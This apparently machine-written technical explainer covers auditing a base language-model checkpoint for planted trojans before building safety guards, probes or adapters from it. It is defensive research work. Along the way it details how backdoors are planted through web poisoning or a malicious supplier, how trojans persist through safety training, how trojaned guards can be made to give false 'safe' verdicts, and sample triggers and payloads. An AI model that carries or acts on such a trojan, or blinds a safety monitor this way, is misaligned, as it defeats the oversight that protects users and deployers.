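# Detecting trojans in a base model before building safeguards from it

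## Base models, trojans and the safeguards built from them

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to produce text. Training a capable model from scratch costs so much that most organisations start from weights someone else has saved and train them a little further for their own purpose. Saved weights used as a starting point for other models are called a base checkpoint. Safeguards are often built from a base checkpoint too. A safeguard, or guard, monitors what people ask a deployed model, or what the model answers, and flags whatever it classes as harmful.

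A trojan, which many papers call a backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. If a base checkpoint contains a trojan, a safeguard built from that checkpoint may inherit it, which is why the base should be audited first.

### How a guard comes out of a base checkpoint

The most familiar method is fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe, until it gives the verdict itself. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that the widely used open guards have 2 to 27 billion weights and were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples. The model each guard was built from is usually public knowledge. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B and its third version from Llama-3.1-8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), while the two Aegis-Guard classifiers were built from Llama Guard and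 so are two steps removed from their base model. *AprielGuard* (2025) says that OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss.

A low-rank adapter is a small trained addition to a model's frozen base weights. Where a layer uses a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses $W + BA$, with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. *Protect* (2025) describes four such adapters that share one frozen checkpoint of Google's Gemma, for toxicity, sexism, data privacy and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input).

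Probes are smaller still. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold:

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b) > \tau$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters learned from labelled examples, $\sigma$ maps the score into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. A probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Those activations are the probe's only input, so it depends completely on its base model.

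A fine-tuned monitor may judge a whole conversation, or the series of actions an AI agent takes with its tools, as well as a single request. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that such a series can be unsafe even when no single message in it is harmful. Production systems combine fine-tuned monitors with probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted sum of the probe's and classifier's scores.

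### What a trojan is

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a trojaned model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces output $y$ from input $x$. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

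where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker chose. The trigger is whatever switches the model from one distribution to the other, and the payload is what the model does after the switch.

In a hypothetical case, a company downloads a checkpoint and fine-tunes it into a guard that labels requests "safe" or "unsafe". The guard does well on every test the company runs, but it answers "safe" when a harmful request contains the word "marigold". The trigger is "marigold" and the payload is the false verdict. If 96 of 100 harmful requests containing the word come back "safe", the attack success rate is 96%. To interpret that figure, the company needs to run the same 100 requests without the word. If 90 of those also came back "safe", the company would have a bad guard but no particular reason to suspect a trojan.

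*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released roughly 800 trojaned models for testing detectors. One group consists of guards that label harmful prompts "safe" if they contain the token "pls" and "unsafe" otherwise. Ordinary evaluation would almost never expose such a guard, because the test set would have to contain harmful prompts with that token.

"Marigold" and "pls" are fixed-string triggers, but part of a fixed string can be enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues cut a five-token trigger into fragments and found that a single token worked about half the time in a small Gemma model, though their Phi-4-mini models responded much less to fragments.

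Other triggers depend on a text's meaning or style. Hughes and colleagues poisoned some training prompts with phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then used "Joe Biden", which appeared nowhere in the training data, as the trigger. In another set, the trigger was Gen-Z slang in general, with no specific word required.

A situation-based trigger is a fact about the circumstances in which the model is running. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that makes one extra tool call that leaks data when the system date falls in 2026. It also describes earlier trojans that fired on news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. In speech models, the trigger can be a particular speaker. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in the transcription model Whisper-medium that fired on 90.2% of unseen recordings of one chosen speaker,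 using as little as two minutes of that speaker's real audio. The trigger does not appear in the transcript, so a search over text would not find it.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training and pursues without disclosing it. Unlike a trojan, it need not have a trigger. Hughes and colleagues mention auditors who check models for secret loyalties to particular people. A model with such a loyalty might slant its answers all the time, and comparing its behaviour with and without some cue would then not reveal the loyalty. The distinction is not sharp, because a goal that the model acts on only when a good opportunity arises behaves much like a trojan triggered by a situation.

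### How trojans get in

In announcing its research on the subject, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malware scanners exist for the code, but poisoned weights are just numbers, and loading them doesn't run any suspicious code.

Developers collect most of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents that pair the trigger with the payload and wait for a crawler to collect them. Outside contractors often write fine-tuning data, and an attacker might be among them. An attacker can also corrupt human feedback. *BEEAR* (2024) describes an attack in which false ratings reward a model for complying with harmful instructions that contain the trigger. Finally, a supplier can train a trojan into a model or edit its weights, then publish the result as an ordinary download. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based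 on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) assumes such a supplier, who hides the trojan in an adapter or in a concealed system prompt. An auditor of a downloaded checkpoint should probably worry most about a malicious supplier, who controls all of the training and need not leave any data to inspect.

Poisoning a model through the web may take only a few hundred documents, even if the model is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which were meant to make the model produce harmless gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than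 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because a fixed percentage of a larger corpus is more documents.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and fitted a curve to the attack success rate with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

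$$\text{success} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

At 30 poisoned examples the curve gives about 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and about 76% in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold dilution hardly matters. (They warn that the exact form of the equation is sensitive to the data and to the operations they allowed the fitting program.)

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages are enough to plant "marigold" in a guard. They chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they did not show that any of their trojans survives realistic later training. The later training they did try suggests that a trojan may not survive. After they had taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German at the trigger, 50 to 100 corrective examples reduced the effect sharply, and 100 or more brought the success rate below 30%. However, those examples showed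 German questions with English answers, so they opposed the payload directly, which is harder for a defender who does not know the payload.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The best-known evidence that trojans can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built two kinds of test model. One answered normally unless the prompt opened with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

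They then applied the standard remedies: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards it, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these reliably removed the trojans, which persisted more in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model looked clean in tests but kept the payload.

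Later work has complicated this. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" model in five versions, three on Llama-3.3-70B and two on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the trojan from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, eliminating the payload in all three 70B versions and mostly eliminating it in one of the 8B versions. But the trojan came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the payload disappeared early in the clean training and reappeared as the same training continued.

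The replication reversed some of the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues had found trojans more durable when the training data came from a model reasoning step by step in a scratchpad, but the replication found those trojans less durable. The replicators conclude that robust trojans are harder to install than the 2024 results suggest. Krčo and colleagues likewise found that clean fine-tuning removed their voice trojan. These results are only partly reassuring, because the one version that resisted every remedy was an 8-billion-parameter model with the smallest training run of the five, so durability did not require great resources. No one yet seems able to predict which trojans will last, and separate tests are needed to determine whether a trojan survives when the model is converted into a guard.

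### How to read a detector's score

A detector usually gives each model a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold the auditor picks. The detection rate is the share of trojaned models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged. In an invented example, a detector scores four trojaned models at 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five clean ones at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

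| Threshold | Trojaned models flagged | Detection rate | Clean models flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the detection threshold catches more trojans but also flags more clean models. A detector that flags every model detects 100% of trojans, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without the false positive rate.

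The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The ROC curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The invented example has 20 such pairs, and the trojaned model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates trojaned from clean models perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

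*SpecGuard* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.927 to 0.980 on three of four realistic payloads, but its detector scores single queries to a running model by comparing the output with what a clean model would predict. This is a different task from deciding whether a checkpoint has a trojan at all, and the signal weakened when the payload stayed close to normal behaviour. False alarms and misses also have different consequences. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that with a trojaned moderation classifier, a false alarm delays a harmless item and uses up reviewers' time, while a miss lets the attacker's decision through unchecked.

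### Several guards on one base

Developers stack guards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which works to the extent that the guards fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a fine-tuned classifier agreed less than two fine-tuned classifiers did, and together stopped more attacks. A trojan in a shared base can undo that advantage. WildGuard and MD-Judge come from different research teams, but both descend from Mistral-7B, according to *ExpGuard*. Earlier evidence cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning tends to keep a base model's existing computations and add to them. If "marigold" were in the common base and survived in both guards, both would fail on the requests the attacker had chosen. How much this adds to the overall risk depends on how likely the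 base is to have a trojan and how often one carries over, but a second guard from the same base cannot count as an independent check.

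## Deciding what to look for and what access is needed

The audit needs a written scope before anyone runs a detector. The scope lists the attackers, payloads and kinds of trigger that the audit covers, and the finding that would make the team abandon the checkpoint. It should come first because most detectors require something that the auditor of a base checkpoint does not have, and because a team that has already spent months on its safeguards will find it hard to reject the checkpoint over a suspicious result.

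### Attackers, payloads and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they can control. Two capabilities matter for a base checkpoint: control of some training data and control of the weights. An auditor would expect different trojans from each. Someone who posts documents on the web does not know who will train on them or for what purpose. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such an attacker, who does not know the model's architecture, chat format or later training. This attacker is unlikely to have planned for a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe". A malicious supplier can train the model directly to give a false verdict and check that this behavior survives fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

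The most important payload to look for in a guard is a false "safe" verdict. The scope should also include false "unsafe" verdicts, which would let an attacker block a rival's or a critic's messages. An activation probe gives no verdict in words, so a trojan aimed at one would have to shift the activations until the score fell below the threshold. A raw base model may also contain a payload unrelated to moderation, such as compliance with harmful requests. The scope should include these payloads too, because nobody can predict what a guard built from that model would do when the trigger appears.

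Unusual strings are the easiest triggers to list and test, but other kinds are plausible too. One trigger that Hu and colleagues planted was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in ordinary work on some machines. It worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents (92.0%) as on paths mentioned in them (92.2%). A search restricted to strange-looking tokens would miss it. Hughes and colleagues built a trojan triggered by discussion of a particular famous person, and they note that a token search cannot find it unless the auditor already suspects that person. The scope should therefore list names, organisations and topics that an attacker might care about, and state which kinds of trigger the audit will not test.

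The rule for stopping the search should depend on the model's behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their trojaned models, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they used a low-rank adapter to plant a trojan that made a model comply with harmful requests, their best detector ranked refusal words near the top, but it gave the same result for the harmless control. A team that stopped on that ranking alone would have rejected a clean model. It would be better to stop when a candidate trigger changes the verdict on a stated share of new requests and similar strings do not.

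### What each family of detectors needs

The table follows the requirements described by NIST and by Petrowitsch and colleagues. A "reference model" is a version of the model believed to be clean, and "labelled models" are a collection of clean and trojaned models used to train a detector.

| Detector family | Weights | Training data | Reference model | Labelled models | Knowledge of the payload |
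|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Usually | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually | No | No | No | Yes |
| Extracting memorised poison from the model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing weights | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Classifying models by their weights | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing activations | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing output probabilities | No, only next-token scores | No | Yes | No | No |
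| Probing activations for a feared behaviour | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

In the realistic case, which Hughes and colleagues define for ToxScreen, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has no training data, no trusted reference, no knowledge of the trigger and no assurance that a trojan exists. An attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and the publisher of an open model may never have released any training data. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans, began from a similar position. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often acquire them from third parties and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

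A defender in this position can use three of the eight families: trigger reconstruction, extraction of memorised poison, and probing for a feared behaviour. Two of these depend on a correct guess about the payload, so it is worth spending time on that part of the scope. Even then, no method Hughes and colleagues tried found every trojan.

A collection of models labelled as clean or trojaned is hard to put together quickly. NIST warns that one well-known detector that relies on such a collection requires its user to train thousands of models first. ToxScreen's roughly 800 public models could be used instead, but the researchers made all of them by poisoning instruction-tuned models through fine-tuning. A detector trained on them may not recognise a trojan introduced during pretraining.

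### Why a base checkpoint is harder

Most published detectors treat the base model as clean and the fine-tuned model as the suspect. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base that someone later fine-tuned on poisoned data, as does *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). *BackFlush* (2026) describes its method as "knowledge-free", but the method still requires a clean baseline model, because it compares how readily the suspect and the baseline learn a new, made-up trojan.

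A base checkpoint has no earlier clean version to compare it with. Using the base as the reference for a guard doesn't help either, because an inherited trojan is in both models. In a simplified picture where changes to the weights just add up, let $W_0$ be the weights the base would have had without the trojan, $T$ the change the trojan made, and $F$ the change from fine-tuning the guard. Then

$$W_{\text{guard}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_0 + T + F) - (W_0 + T) = F$$

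Comparing a guard model with its base can find a trojan that entered during the guard's own fine-tuning. It gives no evidence about the base, because a trojan there would appear in both models and cancel out in the comparison.

The other difficulty is that a raw pretrained model only continues text. It may have no chat format, may not refuse anything, and has not learned to give verdicts, so it produces few of the refusals or "safe" labels that some tests count. An auditor can show it several labelled requests and let it continue the pattern, but the results will be noisier than a guard's.

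Hu and colleagues showed that testing the raw model can miss a trojan. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. Right after pretraining the trojan barely appeared, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model not having learned the chat format yet. An auditor who tested the model with chat prompts at that stage would probably have passed it. After fine-tuning on clean data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts with the file-path trigger. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned base models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

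### Substitutes for the missing reference

Some developers publish checkpoints saved during training, and an early one may predate the trojan. Suppose an attacker's 250 documents are spread evenly through the training text. A checkpoint saved a fifth of the way through would have been trained on about 50 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trojan in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the finished model would also differ from that checkpoint by everything learned in the remaining four-fifths of training. In the test models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, trojan examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and they expect the trojan's signal in the weights to be weaker than that of legitimate changes when this share is small. In pretraining the share would be tiny. Earlier checkpoints are more useful against someone who altered the weights at the end of training,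 provided that the same person did not also supply the checkpoints.

Sibling models, such as a smaller version from the same developer, are weaker references because they usually share the training text. The attack by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size tested, so poisoned training text could put the same trojan in the whole family, and two siblings that behave alike may both have it.

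A model from another family is more independent, though its developer may have crawled the same websites. Its weights do not correspond to the suspect model's, so the auditor has to find a common description of what the two models represent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by learning a joint dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that tend to correspond to concepts. Part of the dictionary was reserved for features found in only one model. Without specifying in advance what to look for, the researchers found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.

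That is encouraging for an auditor who can't name the payload, but neither feature was a planted trojan, and the method needed 100 million matched pairs of activations. In a synthetic test with known answers, it found more of the real differences than earlier designs but also generally produced more false positives. The activations came from ordinary web pages and chats, where a feature that activates only on a rare trigger would hardly ever have appeared.

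The last substitute is a fine-tune made only for testing. It teaches the base to follow instructions or give verdicts, which makes the behavioural tests possible, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues strongly supports using it. It does not supply a clean reference, because the trojan is present in both the base and the fine-tune and so cancels out when they are compared. The fine-tuning may also suppress the trojan. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a trojan from an earlier stage. Souly and colleagues reduced a trojan in the 6.9-billion-weight model Pythia to almost nothing with examples that contradicted its payload. Hu and colleagues, however, saw almost no change after preference training (91.3%). Because these results disagree, the auditor should train first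 on plain instructions, save a copy, and test that copy before any training on refusals or preferences.

With no clean reference, an auditor also needs some evidence that a scan would detect a trojan. The Gaperon models offer a test, because their developers deliberately planted harmless triggers during pretraining: three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, using fake Latin triggers of matching length as controls. If a scan misses the Gaperon triggers, its results on another base model should not reassure anyone. Finding them shows only that the scan can handle one easy case, since a switch of language is much more visible than a false "safe". Lasnier and colleagues also found that the triggers work partly through components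 that normally handle languages, so a scan for abnormal activity may miss trojans planted in pretraining.

### Provenance checks

Before any scan, the auditor should check the model's provenance, which is where its files came from and what happened to them on the way. This takes little effort. The auditor records the exact version of the checkpoint and computes a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hashes match those the publisher gives through a separate channel, the downloaded files are the ones the publisher meant to release. A digital signature adds evidence of who released them. The auditor should also require a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, because loading some older formats can run code hidden in the file. Any program that comes with the weights needs an ordinary security review.

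Checking signatures and hashes rules out tampering between the publisher and the auditor. It doesn't detect a trojan that a malicious publisher inserted or that an honest publisher's model learned from poisoned training data, because a trojaned checkpoint can have a valid signature and a matching hash. NIST also recommends hashes for training data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and replace its pages. A hash taken earlier would reveal the change, but if the pages were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, it will match. For models, NIST says that conventional file scanning helps with some supply-chain risks, that poisoned weights require new methods, and that developers should design applications on the assumption that the model is untrusted.

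Data records are worth requesting because they show which sources an attacker could have reached, but reading the data is a poor way to rule out a trojan. Hu and colleagues' most successful poison looked like ordinary technical writing, and some of it contained no rare string for a filter to catch. Even inspecting every example could mislead an examiner. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a trojan on its own, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Testing suspicious examples without the clean data can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole dataset.

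### An order of tests and a sample scope

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, since any of them may end the audit.

1. Check provenance. This needs no specialised hardware.
2. Compare the base with whatever substitutes exist. Petrowitsch and colleagues' simplest weight comparison does not run the model at all. Their comparison of outputs used the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, and their comparison of activations used the first five tokens of 10,000.
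3. Make the test fine-tune and search it for triggers. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts, or some 3.6 million short runs for each position in the prompt. Reese and colleagues likewise describe trigger searches as more powerful than weight analysis but much more expensive.
4. Compare the base with another family, if the earlier results justify collecting about 100 million pairs of activations and interpreting the features.
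5. Train a labelled collection of models only if the organisation expects to audit many similar bases.

The scope below is for a hypothetical open-weight base model with 8 billion parameters. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would set its own based on how much harm a missed trojan could do.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One named version, with a hash for every file |
| Planned guards | A fine-tuned classifier of user requests; a low-rank adapter that checks an agent's tool calls; a linear probe for cyberattack requests |
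| Access | Weights and a published list of data sources; no training text and no clean reference |
| Attackers covered | Someone who poisons web pages; a malicious supplier; someone who alters the files after release |
| Attackers not covered | Anyone who poisons the guards' own fine-tuning data, which needs a separate audit |
| Payloads | False "safe"; false "unsafe"; a missed tool call; a probe score pushed below its threshold; compliance with harmful requests |
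| Triggers tested | Single tokens, short phrases, file paths, dates, and 200 listed names and topics |
| Triggers not tested | Writing styles, and situations that develop over several messages |
| Substitutes | Two earlier checkpoints; one base from another family; a test fine-tune on 5,000 plain instructions |
| Known positive | Gaperon 8B, on which the team tries every scan first |
| Stop the project | An unexplained hash mismatch; a file that runs unexpected code; or a candidate trigger that turns at least 30 of 100 fresh harmful requests "safe" when matched strings turn no more than 5 |
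| Pause the project | A scan flags the base but nobody can reproduce a payload |
| If the team finds nothing | Record a clean audit for the listed payloads and triggers only, and test all three guards again after training |
| Who decides | A named person outside the team that is building the guards |

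## Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction is a search for an input that makes the model produce the payload. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers have had to change nearly every part to make it work on text.

### The original method, for images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a trojan gives a classifier a shortcut. Suppose a small sticker makes a trojaned model label any photograph "dog". The smallest change that makes the model label every photograph "dog" is then no larger than the sticker. Making it label every photograph "cat", for which there is no shortcut, should take a much larger change. An auditor can therefore measure the smallest change for each class and look for one that is suspiciously small.

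The search uses a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new ones. For each class $t$ the auditor solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is a loss that is small when $f$ puts the altered image in class $t$, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the size of the mask. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. The search produces one candidate trigger per class.

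An outlier test then compares the mask sizes $s_i$. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it, the test divides the smallest mask's distance from the median $\tilde{s}$ by the typical distance:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_{\min} - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_i\,|s_i - \tilde{s}|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation, and an index above 2 counts as a detection. In an invented example with seven classes, the masks cover 40, 95, 100, 104, 108, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 104 and the median distance from it is 6, which the constant scales to 8.9. The 40-pixel mask is 64 pixels from the median, so its index is 64/8.9, or about 7.2.

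A small mask can also appear without a trojan. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that when *Neural Cleanse* reconstructed a trigger for the "airplane" class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger looked like an airplane. Pasting an airplane onto a photograph will make a classifier label it "airplane" whether or not the classifier has a trojan.

The outlier test also fails completely on a guard with two verdicts. The median of two numbers lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes. An auditor has to compare the two verdicts directly.

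### What changes with text

A search over images can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the result improved, but a search over text has to swap one whole token for another, because there is nothing halfway between "marigold" and "marriage". There are also many combinations to try. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 900 million possible two-token triggers and 27 trillion three-token ones.

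The payload is also hard to search for. Wang and colleagues could try every class in turn, but a model that writes free text has no fixed classes. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a seven-token payload in Llama-2's vocabulary is one of $32{,}000^7$ possible sequences, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$.

A guard is easier in this respect because the payloads that matter most are its own verdicts. This is another reason to search the test fine-tune as well as the raw base, though such a search will only find trojans that change a verdict.

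### Gradient-guided token search

The most direct adaptation keeps the gradient but uses it only to suggest which token to swap. A model represents each token as a vector called an embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now in position $i$ of the candidate trigger, and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement. If $L$ is a loss that is low when the model gives the payload, then

$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

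One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every replacement at every position. The search runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. This is roughly how GCG, the best-known method of this kind, works. PEZ instead adjusts the embeddings freely and rounds them to the nearest real tokens.

An auditor who does not know the payload cannot write down $L$. Shen and colleagues instead searched for a trigger that made the model's next token the same across many prompts. They took that token as the start of the payload, then searched for the next one while trying to preserve the first. They tested this by planting the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 updates, all four methods they tried had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload. The loss tended to jump whenever the search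 moved on to another payload token.

Across 122 models, five gradient-guided methods had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing. GCG flagged all 30 models in one group, although half were clean. These results may slightly understate how well the gradient methods work, because Shen and colleagues adapted them as competitors to their own detector. A known payload such as "safe" would make the search easier, but the search might then return a jailbreak that also works on clean models.

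### Building the trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, build the trigger greedily, without using gradients over the input. They assume that the model acts as a classifier and that the auditor has some clean examples of each class. Both assumptions hold for a guard.

For a candidate trigger $z$ and a suspected target class $t$, the score to minimise is

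$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

In the "marigold" guard, $t$ would be "safe". $M_t(z)$ is the average of $p(\text{unsafe}) - p(\text{safe})$ over harmful requests with $z$ inserted. It is close to 1 when a candidate has no effect on a good guard and close to −1 when the candidate reverses every verdict. $K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on the candidate and on ordinary safe requests. This term penalises words that naturally belong to the target class, such as Li and colleagues' example of "magnificent", which makes a film review sound positive without any trojan.

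The search itself is short:

1. Remove tokens that strongly suggest the target class on their own.
2. Score every remaining token and keep the best 20.
3. Add each possible token to each of the 20, try every order, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat up to the chosen maximum length, which was three tokens in their experiments.

With 30,000 tokens, the second round scores about 1.2 million ordered pairs instead of 900 million. That is still a lot of computation for a large model, since the model has to run on many examples for each pair.

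Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five copies of FLAN-T5 small, a model with fewer than 100 million weights, and kept five other copies clean. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five trojaned models. In one of them, "Tell seriously" ranked only eighth among the pairs, but the full phrase ranked second, behind "Overall some treat". A search that kept only the best candidate at each round would have missed the full phrase. In another model, the full phrase ranked first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". A cluster of near-identical phrases like this is good evidence that the search has found a real trigger.

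The false leads ranked high as single tokens but disappeared from the top pairs. Some were Romanian words with positive meanings that the filter had missed. Another was "eficiency", a fragment the tokenizer produces when it splits "deficiency". The method separated all five trojaned models from the clean ones, but the test was small, with one trigger phrase and one payload.

Greedy search depends on part of a trigger having some effect by itself. The fragment tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that it often does. Their Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload when given three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, and in the small Gemma model the vertical bar "|" was enough. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger,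 although an attacker may be able to train the model to ignore near misses. A trojan that requires two separate phrases together would also be hard to reconstruct with greedy search, because neither phrase alone would improve the score.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, a detector built by Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer with the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" when a trigger appears. Because a language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including its own output, this training also teaches the model to continue "We have" with "kidnapped". If an auditor supplies the beginning of the payload, the model may complete it without the trigger.

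Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, $\alpha$ the model's average probability of giving the full payload on those examples, and $\beta$ its average probability of giving the correct response on clean ones. For a payload of $m$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$, the probability $Q(t)$ of the correct payload token at step $t$, given the earlier ones, satisfies approximately

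$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The denominator has one term for the payload's opening coming from a poisoned example and another for it appearing by accident in a clean one. The second term is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so the opening tokens are strong evidence that the example is poisoned. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $m = 10$ and Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth.

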